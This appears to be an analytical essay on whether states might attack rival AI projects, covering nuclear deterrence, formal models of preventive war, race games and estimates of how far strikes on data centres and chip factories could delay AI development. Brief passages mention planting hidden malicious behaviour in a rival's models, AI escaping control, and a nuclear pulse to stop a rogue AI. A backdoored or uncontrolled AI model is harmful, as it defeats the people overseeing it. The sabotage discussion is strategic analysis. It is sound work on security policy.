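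Secure retaliation deters an invasion aimed at regime change, but it does much less to deter subversion, which has no obvious starting point and may have no identifiable author. Fearon concedes that little could be done about an AGI that quickly persuaded huge majorities to adopt its owner's opinions, but thinks this is fanciful and expects AI propaganda to spread distrust instead. Even that distrust might frighten a ruling party that depends on controlling public opinion.

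The last fear, that a rival's AI will escape control, is just as strong even if the nuclear deterrent holds. A nuclear-armed state can threaten the government that takes the risk but cannot deter an accident. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, but argue that anyone who expects superintelligence to overpower the great powers' armed forces should worry about it more. Such an AI would probably have improved very fast, leaving little time to develop controls, and its makers would be as vulnerable to it as their enemies.

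### Why a large AI lead may fall short of domination

Fearon includes superintelligence in "AGI" and still doubts that it would undo the effects of nuclear weapons. A state without AGI that can destroy some of an attacker's cities remains dangerous to invade, even for an attacker with swarms of AI-piloted drones. It can also resist extortion over anything it considers vital. To escape this danger, the attacker would need either a disarming strike or a nearly perfect defence. Both would require thousands of steps to work the first time, with no realistic rehearsal, so even a very capable AI would struggle to estimate the chance of success. If neither is achievable, Fearon sees little reason to panic about who gets to AGI first, or to attack.

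Fearon compares war between major powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which the stronger side could win even if it cared less about the prize. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war or by using a few weapons. A state that is losing on the battlefield can keep bidding, so the outcome depends heavily on who cares more. For example, the United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea but has been unable to make Kim Jong Un stop building nuclear weapons.

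A state that is dominated but not disarmed can still threaten nuclear retaliation. If the leader in AI orders a nuclear-armed rival to give up a province or replace its government, the rival can refuse, and the leader must then decide whether the demand is worth the loss of several cities. Because the rival will still be able to refuse next year, it has no need to attack an AI laboratory today and can wait to see whether the demand ever comes. A state that expects to lose its deterrent cannot wait, because it may have no way to threaten retaliation by the time the demand comes.

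The fallback has limits. A patient leader could strip the rival of most of its influence through a series of demands, each too small to justify risking nuclear war. The threat also works only by creating some risk of nuclear war. Fearon names Berlin, Cuba, Kashmir and Taiwan as the sort of disputes that states might care about enough to accept a high risk.

Hendrycks and Khoja think sole possession of superintelligence would differ in kind from the military gaps that states have tolerated before, because the leader could keep fielding new weapons faster than its rivals could counter the old ones. They write that the leader could dominate its rivals completely, and "might even undermine nuclear deterrence altogether".

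The rest of the claim depends on the loss of the deterrent, although the word "even" makes that loss sound like an extra. If the victim could still retaliate, the leader would have to weigh every use of its superweapons against the risk to its own cities. It could dominate the victim completely only if its AI disarmed the victim or controlled the people who would order a launch. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation that runs a podcast, Sam Winter-Levy similarly says that AI's advantages will not necessarily let one state dominate another completely while nuclear deterrence lasts, but that they could if AI undermines deterrence.

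Nobody can settle by argument what a superintelligence could do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that people wondering whether it could disarm a nuclear state may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. Fearon objects that if we assume AGI could have any power consistent with physics, the only rational policy is to destroy all work on it everywhere, immediately and by force if necessary. This objection is a good reason to ask for a specific account of how a superintelligence would disarm a nuclear state.

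### Cheap production as a route to a disarming strike

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Pimpale, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, argues that AI could make a disarming strike affordable even without superintelligence. Pimpale argues that such strikes have been too expensive rather than physically impossible, and that AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. The leading state could then afford to build radar satellites to find submarines and mobile launchers, underwater drones to follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of orbital interceptors to stop the surviving missiles, all at the same time. Better accuracy would also allow smaller warheads, which might keep deaths in the tens of thousands and make leaders more willing to consider an attack.

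In a longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale estimates that the leader would need two to five years to build all this after gaining a sufficient lead in AI. Only the United States and China could attempt it. Russia appears in the essay only as a target.

Pimpale's argument depends on how much each side must spend to counter the other's latest purchase. In the article's illustration, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so the defence goes bankrupt first. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the missile's price stays the same, the defence gains the advantage. But that is a hundredfold cut, and the tenfold cut the article forecasts would only bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile.

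A tenfold cut in costs is ambitious. Pimpale cites the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where research and administration make up roughly half to 70 per cent of spending. If AI made both free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach ten, production costs would also have to fall by about 70 to 80 per cent. Pimpale gives reasons to expect some of that fall. For example, a device that helps a satellite find its orientation can cost over $100,000, mostly because of testing and design, while its parts may cost only a few thousand.

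The date could turn out to be earlier or later. The longer essay predicts that AI will handle multi-day tasks independently in the early 2030s. METR's latest results suggest this will happen sooner, but the satellites and factories would still take years to build. Fearon objects that nobody could rehearse the attack, and lower costs would not change that. The defender would have its own countermeasures too.

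Pimpale's scenario only has to seem plausible to a frightened general staff to motivate an attack. It also makes the two motives harder to separate, because the ability to launch a disarming strike comes from an industrial lead. A government that would accept being poorer than its rival might still attack to stop the rival's factories from producing a hundred thousand interceptors. Pimpale suggests that if the leading state displayed its superiority openly, the other side might capitulate without fighting, in which case disarmament would be the means of domination.

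Pimpale warns that sabotaging the leader's AI would work only if the lagging state acted before the leader had trained the systems it needed. The lagging state would therefore have to attack based on a forecast about manufacturing costs. A more cautious government might wait for the satellites to go up and attack those instead, since thousands of them would be easy to detect. This would be risky because the leader might disguise orbital weapons as something harmless, such as data centres in space.

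### What leaders believe

A war could start even if Fearon is right about all the engineering. In another chapter of Kreps and colleagues, Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about the speed and consequences of AI progress matter more for deterrence than the actual speed and consequences. A leader deciding whether to attack compares war with the peace they expect. Mueller gives the example of Japan, which began a disastrous war in 1941 out of strategic desperation. Chinese leaders might feel the same way if they expected to lose the AGI race decisively.

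Brundage, in the same volume, warns that a state might feel an overwhelming need to strike first, even on incomplete information, if it thought a rival was close to AI that could instantly neutralise its nuclear deterrent. Governments had years during the Cold War to develop the idea of mutual destruction and the diplomacy that made it safer, but AI could change the strategic position within weeks or months. He also thinks a state might attack because it expected unstoppable cyberweapons or a massive gap in economic growth.

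Disbelief in superintelligence can also prevent an attack. Rendall and colleagues, like MAIM's critics, expect many policymakers to dismiss it as science fiction. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that a state might take a similar risk if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

Governments are probably more receptive to the fear of disarmament than to the fear of domination by superintelligence. Nuclear forces already have staff who assess whether submarines can hide and orders can get through, so if an officer reports that AI is making submarines easier to find, they know the problem and have a budget for it. An adviser who predicts that a company's research software will end the country's independence first has to persuade people of a theory.

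The newsletter Import AI, discussing Burdette and Demelash's work for RAND, asks whether it is better to tell policymakers how much powerful AI may change the world or to keep mostly quiet, since belief in powerful AI makes an attack more likely. Mueller advises a leading state not to oversell what AGI will do for its armed forces, but he doubts that Washington could control the message, because AI companies attract investment by making large claims.

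### What each motive predicts

These predictions follow from the logic of each fear and are not findings about how states have behaved.

| Loss feared | Likely attacker | When | How hard | Assurance that might help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second strike | A nuclear state behind in AI, especially one with few survivable weapons | Before the rival's new weapons or defences work, or in a crisis | Up to missile strikes if sabotage fails | Limits on missile defence and submarine tracking |
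| Conventional superiority or parity | A state with allies or disputed territory to defend | Before or during a regional war | Theft and sabotage, with strikes if fighting has begun | Regional arms limits |
| Economic and political independence | A close competitor | No clear deadline | Theft and light sabotage | Access to the technology and its profits |
| The regime | A government unsure of its own public | When foreign influence seems to be working | Mostly covert action | Promises of non-interference, which are hard to verify |
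| Control over AI | Any capable state, including an ally | Before AI research becomes fully automated | Enough to stop the project | Inspections and shared safety rules |

Fear of falling behind economically predicts little about whether Russia would attack, because Russia has long been behind. Fear of disarmament, however, makes it one of the most likely attackers, because it has much nuclear security to lose and, unlike China, cannot try to catch up in AI instead.

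The fear of losing control of AGI should apply to every project, including the attacker's own. If a state wrecked a rival's laboratory in the name of safety and then automated its own research, rivals could reasonably conclude that it cared more about the balance of power than about safety.

Even a desperate state has reason to limit its attack. Katzke and Futerman point out that all-out American nuclear retaliation would be about as bad for China or Russia as an American superintelligence. They expect an attacker to use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or possibly a few small nuclear weapons, and hope that the war stays limited. The attacker would also have to act before the superintelligence existed. If it could still deter the United States afterwards, the superintelligence would not have given the United States the decisive advantage that justified the attack.

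The state leading the AGI race might also attack, to hold on to its dominant position. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier version of their RAND study, Burdette and Demelash (2025) also rate a war to keep an AGI monopoly as the more likely kind. But a leader attacking a nuclear-armed rival faces the same retaliation as any other attacker, so this war too becomes much more tempting if AGI has already made a disarming strike possible.

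The assurances suited to each motive conflict little, but each leaves the other motive unaddressed. If China or Russia mainly fears for its deterrent, the United States could keep its lead in AI and offer limits on the systems that threaten nuclear forces. It is currently pursuing more of these systems, including a missile shield called Golden Dome and a constellation of radar satellites due to begin launching in 2028. Pimpale doubts that a leading state would sign a treaty limiting such systems, since only the weaker side would gain from it. But the leader would also gain if the treaty removed the weaker side's main reason to attack.

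If the weaker side fears wider domination, those limits would not be enough, and it would want a share of the technology or a halt to the race. Katzke and Futerman favour a halt that each side can verify. They also observe that a rival may hold back from attacking because it thinks it can still win, but it would think so only in a very close race, where neither side can slow down for safety without risking defeat.

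## Formal models of preventive war applied to AI

A state may dread a rival's AI project because it fears being disarmed or dominated, but that fear doesn't explain why the two would fight instead of making a deal. War is wasteful, so there should usually be a deal that both sides prefer to fighting. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, each has an even chance of winning it in a war, and the war would do 20 in damage to each. Fighting is then worth 30 to each on average, so both would do better with any split that gives each more than 30.

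Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, found two main reasons why rational leaders might fail to reach such a deal. They may hide how strong or determined they are, because bluffing can win better terms. Or they may agree about each side's strength and determination but be unable to trust each other to keep the deal, which is the commitment problem.

### The commitment problem

In Fearon's model, a rising state makes a demand in every period, and a declining state either accepts it or goes to war. After the first period, the rising state's chance of winning a war goes up from r₁ to r₂ and stays there. From then on it demands as much as it can get without provoking a war. The best it can offer beforehand is to demand nothing in the first period. If the decline is steep enough, one good period cannot make up for all the worse ones to come, so the declining state attacks. This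 happens when

d·r₂ − r₁ > c(1 − d)²

where c is the declining state's cost of war, and d, the discount factor, is the value of each period relative to the one before.

In this model, both states know how strong they are and what the other wants, and neither wants war for its own sake. Fearon also stresses that the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will later have to accept, not because it expects the rival to attack it. In his example, the war over Kuwait, Iraq was not going to invade the United States, but it could have gained a great deal of leverage over countries that needed its oil. The standard theory is therefore closer to the fear of wider domination than to the fear of nuclear disarmament.

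The declining state also has a commitment problem. If it could credibly promise to fight later rather than accept worse terms, the rising state would gain no leverage, and the declining state would have no reason to attack now. A secure second-strike capability partly solves this problem by making a later threat to resist more believable.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a more general condition: bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than the states save by not fighting. Let w be the share of the stake that war destroys and Δ the rise in the rising state's chance of winning. If both states are patient, the declining state attacks when

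Δ(1 − w) > w

If war destroys a fifth of the stake, a shift of more than 25 percentage points is enough to cause preventive war. If war destroys half, the shift would have to exceed 100 points, which is impossible. Taken literally, this means no state would fight a nuclear war to avoid decline. But the worst outcome for a state in Powell's model is losing the whole stake, and a state that expects a rival to disarm it and then destroy it fears something worse.

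The speed of a shift in power matters as much as its size. When war destroys a fifth of the stake, a sudden shift of 40 points causes a war, but four shifts of 10 points do not, because the rising state can make enough concessions to satisfy its rival at each step. Automated AI research is worrying in these models because it could compress many small shifts into one large one.

Fearon argues that states can avoid preventive war if the rising state can limit or share its new strength. European powers that took territory in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries sometimes let rivals make compensating gains. The leader in AI could similarly share its technology or cap its research. But sharing changes the balance of power before the next negotiation. Fearon finds that such concessions lead to war only when even the smallest possible one causes a jump in power. A finished model is harder to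 share gradually than advanced chips, which can be transferred in small lots.

Powell also describes a route to war that doesn't require a sudden shift in power. A state may fight because deterring a threat indefinitely would cost more than trying to eliminate it. A country that had to rebuild its nuclear forces after every advance in a rival's AI might reason this way.

The usual account of preventive war assumes that fighting solves the commitment problem, but Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object in *The Armed Peace* that it does not explain how. This objection is serious for AI because if an attacker destroys data centres but leaves the engineers and their knowledge, the rival can rebuild and still cannot credibly promise to behave well afterwards.

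### A worked example

The numbers that follow are an illustration, not an estimate. A declining state holds a stake worth 1 in each period, so keeping it for ever is worth 1/(1 − d). If the state attacks, it pays a cost c and has a chance p of settling the contest in its favour. If it waits, it gets 1 for this period and then V, which is whatever it expects after the rival pulls ahead. It attacks if

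p/(1 − d) − c > 1 + d·V

With p = 0.5 and d = 0.9, the total stake is 10 and an attack is worth 5 − c. If the worst outcome of waiting is subordination, in which the state loses the whole stake but survives, then V = 0, waiting is worth 1, and the state attacks when c is below 4.

Now suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the rival disarms and destroys the state, which values its own destruction at −10. Then V = −5, waiting is worth 1 − 4.5 = −3.5, and the state attacks when c is below 8.5. This threshold is more than twice as high as when the state fears only subordination. A state that expected to keep 45 per cent of the stake (V = 4.5) would not attack even if c were zero.

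Two assumptions, both easy to change, bias the inequality in favor of attack. The first is that the state's payoff is no worse than zero if the attack fails, although the rival's project would then continue and might still lead to the state's destruction. The second is that success is permanent, although a more realistic attack would only delay the project.

| Assumption | Attacks to avoid subordination if c is below | Attacks to avoid a 50% chance of destruction if c is below |
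|---|---|---|
| Original example | 4 | 8.5 |
| A failed attack leaves the state facing the same future | 4 | 6.25 |
| The same, and a successful attack buys only two extra periods | 0.36 | 0.78 |

The last row matters most for AI. A state that can only delay its rival has little reason to attack out of either fear unless it can use the delay well.

The cost c also includes the chance of nuclear retaliation but doesn't show it separately. Suppose again that success is permanent, that a failed attack leaves the original danger in place, and that retaliation would destroy the attacker whether or not the attack had worked. Ignoring other costs, the state would accept up to a 27 per cent chance of retaliation to avoid subordination and up to a 49 per cent chance to avoid the danger of destruction.

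These figures are very high, partly because the example makes destruction only as bad as the whole stake is good. If destruction is ten times worse, at −100, the state will accept only a 4 per cent chance of it to avoid subordination, but still 32 per cent to avoid disarmament. Being disarmed also carries a chance of destruction, so making destruction worse makes both options worse.

This supports the view that fear for the deterrent is the stronger motive for a dangerous attack, at least for a state that believes the threat. It does not show that the threat is real, since the 50 per cent is an assumption. The example also allows only two choices, whereas a real government would have safer alternatives. It could also choose a heavier attack, which might raise both the chance of success and the losses.

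### What secrecy adds

Fearon and Powell mostly treat a shift in power as something that happens to states, such as unequal economic growth, but a state chooses to start a weapons programme. *Known Unknowns* (2014), by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, models that choice. If a rival can see the programme and attack before it is finished, the state does not start one. The threat of attack is then enough to keep the peace, which is roughly what MAIM's supporters hope for. If the state can hide the programme, it may try to finish before anyone notices. Its rival knows this and may attack on ambiguous evidence, sometimes hitting a state that was building nothing. Debs and Monteiro apply the argument to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

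In a simpler game, again only an illustration, a watching state has no information about what its rival is doing. It loses 5 if the rival secretly finishes a programme, but can prevent this for certain by attacking, at a loss of 1. The watcher would always attack if the rival built more than 20 per cent of the time, which would make building pointless, and would never attack if the rival built less often than that, which would make building safe. In equilibrium the rival therefore builds 20 per cent of the time, and because the watcher cannot tell when, four out of five attacks hit a rival with no programme.

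If an attack cost 2.5 instead, the rival would build half the time, and only half the attacks would be mistakes. Debs and Monteiro similarly find that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely a state is to launch it against a country that is not arming. Better sabotage tools could therefore lead to more attacks on harmless projects.

AI fits both kinds of model. A secret government effort to automate AI research would be a choice, and a rival could try to deter it. The growth of a large commercial AI industry is harder to deter, because most of it happens for commercial reasons. In that case, openness would prevent mistakes but wouldn't solve the commitment problem, since everyone would still see the shift in power coming.

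In her chapter in Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when states cannot tell what their rivals can do, what they intend or what they would fight over. Progress in AI is harder to observe than a missile stockpile because it is hidden in code, data and private computing clusters. Private companies add to the uncertainty by following their own timetables. Kreps concludes that a faster and more open race could be safer than a slow and opaque one. AGI itself might then help governments predict how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions.

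Kreps assumes that governments and companies can see roughly how well rival models perform and how much computing power goes into them. She expects partial precursors soon but full AGI only in 15 to 30 years, an estimate that looks too long given the progress of 2026. She acknowledges that a state may lose out if it is open while its rival stays secretive, and that leaders might put too much trust in a flawed AI forecast. Her remedies include tracking computing power, auditing hardware and using energy consumption as evidence of a developer's activity.

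Her argument for openness fits the formal models better than her argument for speed does. A faster race shortens the time in which states may misjudge one another, but it also makes power shift more in each period, which causes war in Powell's model. Brundage, in the same volume, argues against speed because developers in a hurry cut corners on safety and security.

### The beliefs that make an attack likeliest

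Burdette and Demelash, who build on Fearon and on Debs and Monteiro, apply this theory to AGI without equations. Import AI quotes their four main variables: the kind of shift in power leaders expect, how well different preventive strategies would work, what those strategies would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. In the worked example, the strategies' effectiveness is p and their cost is c. The other two variables affect V, because a state expects a worse future if its rival will be much stronger and is likely to abuse its strength.

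Burdette and Demelash find that an attack is most likely when leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the changes to be rapid and the first state to keep its lead. Slow diffusion makes an attack less likely, because a state that is behind can still hope to catch up. Even a leader with all these beliefs would attack only if they thought force could prevent the shift in power without starting a general war that would be just as bad. They also recommend dispersing, hardening and duplicating data centres, which would lower an attacker's chance of success.

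A leader could easily adopt the beliefs that favour an attack at about the same time. If they became convinced that AI was about to improve itself very quickly, they might also conclude that the shift in power would be larger, faster and more permanent than they had thought.

Burdette and Demelash worry more about a state that already has a monopoly on AGI. These models of declining states apply to it too if its rival is about to catch up, because its relative power is then declining. It may also have better weapons for the attack, which would raise p and lower c.

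Other writers who use the same theory disagree about the danger. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's two explanations to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war before one state develops it, mainly because of commitment problems. RAND's introduction to a 2025 article by Burdette, Mueller and two colleagues lists preventive war among six ways AI might cause a war but advises readers not to worry too much about them. Fearon's theory cannot settle this disagreement because it takes the size of the shift in power as an input.

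### Games of racing, sabotage and restraint

Several newer models let both sides choose a policy at the same time. In Root's simplest game, the United States and China play once. Their economies grow most if they cooperate, but sabotage is each side's best choice whatever the other does, so both choose it. Root then adds "wonder weapons" (which follow from AGI breakthroughs), repeated play and the option of striking first, and finds that each makes the situation less stable. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he adds shared dangers, such as misuse or loss of control.

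The first result follows from the type of game. Root uses a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player always gains by turning on the other, although both would be better off if neither did. In an example with invented payoffs, a state gets 4 if it alone commits sabotage, 3 if neither does, 1 if both do and 0 if only its rival does. Sabotage is then the better choice whatever the rival does. If the risk of reprisal lowers the lone saboteur's payoff by 2, attacking a peaceful rival yields 2 instead of 3, so mutual restraint becomes stable too, although mutual sabotage remains possible. Which game real states are in depends on how likely and how painful reprisal is, and the model cannot determine that.

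Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, leave attacks out altogether. Each of two identical countries either develops AI at a baseline pace or accelerates by spending less on safety. Exactly one gets AGI first and receives A, while the other receives a smaller benefit, B. If only one accelerates, the slower country still has a chance x, below one half, of winning. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the extra danger. Everything then turns on whether

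(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

When the harm from acceleration, c, is small enough, each country accelerates whatever the other does. When c is larger, mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable. A country that expects its rival to accelerate does best to accelerate too, whatever the value of c, because in the model the full harm applies as soon as one country accelerates. Abraham and colleagues note that the game would change if the danger were greater when both accelerated.

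If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, the left-hand side is 2, so restraint is possible if the harm from the shared danger exceeds 2. Abraham and colleagues assume that B is positive, so the loser still benefits from the winner's AGI. If losing meant probable destruction and B were −50, the harm would have to exceed 15 for restraint to be possible. Fear of disarmament therefore makes a race harder to stop, even in a game where nobody can attack.

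In a version of the model with many rounds, AGI arrives at an unpredictable time and each country earns something from ordinary AI in the meantime. Cooperation gets harder in this version as AGI gets closer. Suppose each country must choose one pace and keep to it, and accelerating is worth 1 more than restraint if AGI arrives in the current round. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, restraint lasts as long as it earns at least about 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 per cent, restraint has to earn at least 1 more.

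If the countries can react to each other, they can agree to hold back until one of them cheats and then race permanently. This works when AGI is probably far off, mutual restraint leaves them better off in the meantime than mutual racing, and each country notices cheating. Repetition can therefore help here, although it makes matters worse in Root's game.

A bleaker model, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), compares the AI race with a nuclear standoff. In the standoff, a first strike is worthwhile only if the expected gain outweighs the loss from launching it and the risk of retaliation. If launching lowers the attacker's payoff by 1 and retaliation lowers it by 100, a strike with an even chance of success is worthwhile only for a prize above 102. With a 10 per cent chance of success, the prize has to exceed 910. The AI race has no such restraint in this model,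 because the first state to get a controllable AGI dominates the other completely and waiting does not reduce the risk of catastrophe.

This conclusion follows from assuming that the loser gets a payoff of about zero and cannot retaliate. That doesn't hold for a state that is behind in AI but has a secure second strike, so the model assumes the answer to the question Fearon and his critics are debating.

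*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) examines how bad an uncontrolled superintelligence would have to be before states preferred to pause. It distinguishes four worlds by the cost of catastrophe, using a 15 per cent risk based on surveys of experts. In one, both states accept that racing will probably end in ruin, but they race because they fear the rival's victory more. In another, both would rather pause together, but each fears that the other will exploit the pause.

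Katzke and Futerman think a race to superintelligence resembles this last case, which they call a trust dilemma. Each state prefers to hold back if it expects the other to hold back, but prefers to race if it expects the other to race. Their payoff table gives each state 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. As printed, it also gives 2 to a state that holds back alone and 0 to the one that races, which would make restraint the best choice whatever the other state does. That contradicts their text, so the 2 and the 0 are presumably swapped.

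With the figures corrected, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 per cent chance that its rival will too. This is encouraging, but it depends on valuing mutual restraint at 10. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, the state would need to be more than 50 per cent sure. Katzke and Futerman themselves give a less encouraging example, in which the United States would build superintelligence if it saw a 10 per cent risk of losing control of it and a 20 per cent chance that China would build one if America did not.

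They also argue that the United States could race without a serious risk of war only under one of three conditions:

- Its nuclear-armed rivals do not understand what superintelligence would mean.
- It can hide how close it is.
- Its rivals think they have a good enough chance of winning the race themselves.

Katzke and Futerman dismiss the first condition, that the rival does not understand superintelligence, because such a rival would not be racing, and America would then have no reason to race either. But American companies have commercial reasons to build superintelligence whatever Beijing thinks. The evidence that Chinese policymakers care more about applications than AGI suggests the condition may partly hold for now, though it could stop holding very quickly.

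They doubt the second because a large project is hard to hide. Secrecy might also give China more reason to attack, because better security would make it harder for China to keep up by stealing American research. The third holds only in a very close race.

All three conditions concern what the rival knows or expects to lose. They leave out other reasons the rival might not attack, such as a secure deterrent or fear of reprisal.

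## Technical assessments of whether an attack could stop an AI project

Formal models of preventive war assume values for the chance that an attack works and the length of the delay it causes. The few attempts to estimate these values for AI suggest that an attacker could delay a frontier project, perhaps by a few years, but probably could not end it.

### Cyberattack and covert damage

Hackers inside a developer's network could corrupt a training run, steal or delete saved versions of the model, or shut down cooling and power, much as the Stuxnet program wrecked Iranian centrifuges. Most of this damage would be temporary. A developer that catches a corrupted run can go back to an earlier saved version. Exploiting a software flaw also tends to reveal it, so the developer can fix it. After a few incidents, the developer would probably disconnect its most important computers from outside networks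 and screen its staff more carefully.

Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, gives three reasons why cyberattacks have rarely had broad, lasting effects. Attackers struggle to predict what their operations will do, secrecy rules hinder them, and they cannot assemble enough experts to carry out sophisticated attacks at scale. He expects AI agents to help mainly with the shortage of experts. That would make cyberattack a more effective form of sabotage, though the state that leads in AI would also have the best agents for defence. A government that wanted to delay a project by six months would still struggle to predict the effect of its attack, and might instead cause a two-week delay or a regional blackout.

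An attacker might do more lasting harm by making a developer distrust its own AI. IAPS suggests that China could plant hidden malicious behaviour in American models during training, or merely claim to have done so. The United States might then hesitate to use those models for the military work needed to gain a decisive advantage. It could retrain them using data and code it had checked, but this would take time.

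Saboteurs could also damage a site in person. IAPS imagines China secretly hiring American criminals to cut cables, damage grid connections or even blow up data centres. Fences, guards and cameras are meant to stop them, but much of the cooling and power equipment is outdoors. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, quotes Sam Winter-Levy as saying that an attacker who disables some of the cooling units can take a whole data centre offline. But if the chips are unharmed, the site can restart once the owner replaces the damaged equipment.

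### Why lost computing power comes back

Bombs or missiles could also destroy the chips. One simulation estimates how attacks on American and Chinese computing power would change the date at which each country reaches superintelligence, using forecasts of its computing power and a model of software progress. In the simulation, destroying 50 to 90 per cent of a country's present computing power has little effect on the date, because the country adds so much more every year.

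In a simplified model where a country's computing power doubles every year, an attack that destroys 90 per cent of it but spares the chip factories returns the country to its level of 3.3 years earlier. But the factories were already on course to double the original stock within a year, so they replace the lost computing power in 11 months. Two years after the attack, the country is only about four months behind schedule. Recovering from the loss of 50 per cent would take 7 months, so destroying 90 per cent instead adds only 4 months to the recovery. Real recovery would be slower, because chips also need buildings and electricity.

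Much of an AI project also survives the loss of its hardware:

- **Trained models.** A model is a set of files, and its developer can keep copies elsewhere. The copies can run on any suitable chips that remain, so the attacker would still face the rival's best existing AI.
- **Research knowledge.** The developer still knows which methods worked, and better software allows fewer chips to do the same job.
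- **People.** Unless the attacker also kills or intimidates the researchers, they can start again.
- **Chips elsewhere.** A government can take chips from other companies, and a developer can stop serving customers and use its own chips for research.

In the simulation, if the government gives the leading developer 90 per cent of the surviving computing power and the developer uses all of it for research, this nearly cancels the delay from a combined attack on data centres and chip factories. A weaker attack could backfire. If a Chinese blockade of Taiwan frightened the US government into pooling the country's chips, the leading American developer might end up with more computing power than it would have had without the blockade.

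In the simulation, no attack in the final year before superintelligence delays it by more than three years, even a campaign that destroys 90 per cent of the existing computing power and then 90 per cent of whatever the country adds each month. Across all the dates and methods considered, the delay is roughly one to five years.

These figures could be too low. The simulation covers only attacks on computing power, and assumes that the victim keeps paying for new data centres during the bombing. Private investors and insurers might well refuse, leaving the government to pay. The figures also depend on automated research improving AI software very quickly. If it does not, losing chips would set the rival's project back further, but the project would also be less frightening.

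### Chip factories and high-altitude nuclear bursts

An attack on chip production can cause a longer delay than an attack on data centres because it removes computing power the project does not yet have. At most about ten plants make and package the most advanced chips, and destroying them would probably remove over 90 per cent of new computing power for years. The greatest delay in the simulation is nearly ten times that from attacking the largest data centres alone.

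An attack on Taiwan's chip factories works best early, before anyone has much evidence that the rival's AI is dangerous. By the time the evidence is persuasive, the rival has already installed most of the chips it needs. The factories mainly supply American companies, but China also relies heavily on imported and smuggled Nvidia chips, so a Chinese attack would set back China's own AI industry.

The top rung of Delaney's ladder is a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere. Its electromagnetic pulse would spread so widely that the attacker would not need to find each data centre. IAPS thinks that a few such explosions could set American AI back by years, and that the United States probably could not intercept every missile. This is a rough judgement, and IAPS does not calculate how many data centres would fail or how long repairs would take. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical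 Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examines the same kind of pulse as a way to stop a rogue AI that has spread around the world, and calls the analysis preliminary. An explosion over the United States would be a nuclear attack on the whole country to stop one industry, and models and chips stored abroad could survive it.

### Dozens of targets or hundreds

*Superintelligence Strategy*, which introduced MAIM, argues that AI projects are easy to sabotage because their data centres are large, visible and slow to replace. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects that there are hundreds of targets, too many to hit without nuclear weapons. Both can be right, because a single site may be easy to disable even if a national industry is very hard to stop.

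AI data centers are visible enough for Epoch AI to track them from satellite images and public permits, and an intelligence service can presumably do better. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Even if an attacker destroyed all 86, in every country that has them, more than half of the world's total would remain.

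The power capacity of the largest individual site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The largest site Epoch AI had observed by late May 2026 had the computing power of about 760,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and one planned for the start of 2028 would have the equivalent of 3.7 million. But the global total is growing too. An earlier Epoch AI count put it at roughly 15 million H100 equivalents, so the largest site probably held less than 5 per cent of the total by late May.

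The number of targets depends on what the attacker wants to stop. One developer may rely on a handful of sites for its most advanced work, so an attacker could disrupt it temporarily without hitting hundreds of targets. In the simulation, a multi-year delay to a whole country requires hitting at least several dozen sites, and each may contain several buildings or grid connections that the attacker has to hit separately. That brings the total closer to the hundreds Mazarr claims. His claim is convincing about stopping a national AI industry, but less so about delaying a single company.

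Ownership of AI computing power is more concentrated than its location. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Concentrated ownership does little to help an attacker with missiles, but it could help the American government after an attack, since the government would need to deal with only a few companies to pool the surviving chips.

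*Data Centers 2026* reports that developers are also learning to train models across several buildings and campuses. The two largest clusters it describes, both Google's, each include multiple campuses and handle ordinary cloud computing as well as AI. If one campus fails, the developer may be able to continue more slowly on the others, although the links between them become another weak point. An attack on these mixed-use sites could also cut off cloud services to businesses that have nothing to do with frontier AI.

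Hardening data centres could make attacks even more difficult. Some data centres in the United States, China and Europe are already in disused mines, caves and Cold War bunkers. But a huge AI site needs a lot of electricity and cooling, so some of its equipment would probably remain exposed even if the chips were underground. IAPS points out that moving American AI into protected sites would take time and money, which might let China catch up without an attack.

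### What China could reach

China probably lacks the conventional weapons to attack dozens of data centres on the American mainland. Its DF-41 and DF-5B missiles have the range, but they are nuclear missiles, so Washington could easily mistake a conventional attack with them for a nuclear one. Public evidence on this is limited, and China may be developing other long-range weapons. According to the simulation's analysis, a Chinese first strike on American AI is almost infeasible, because China would have to hit more targets than the United States would, with armed forces that are less able to operate far from home.

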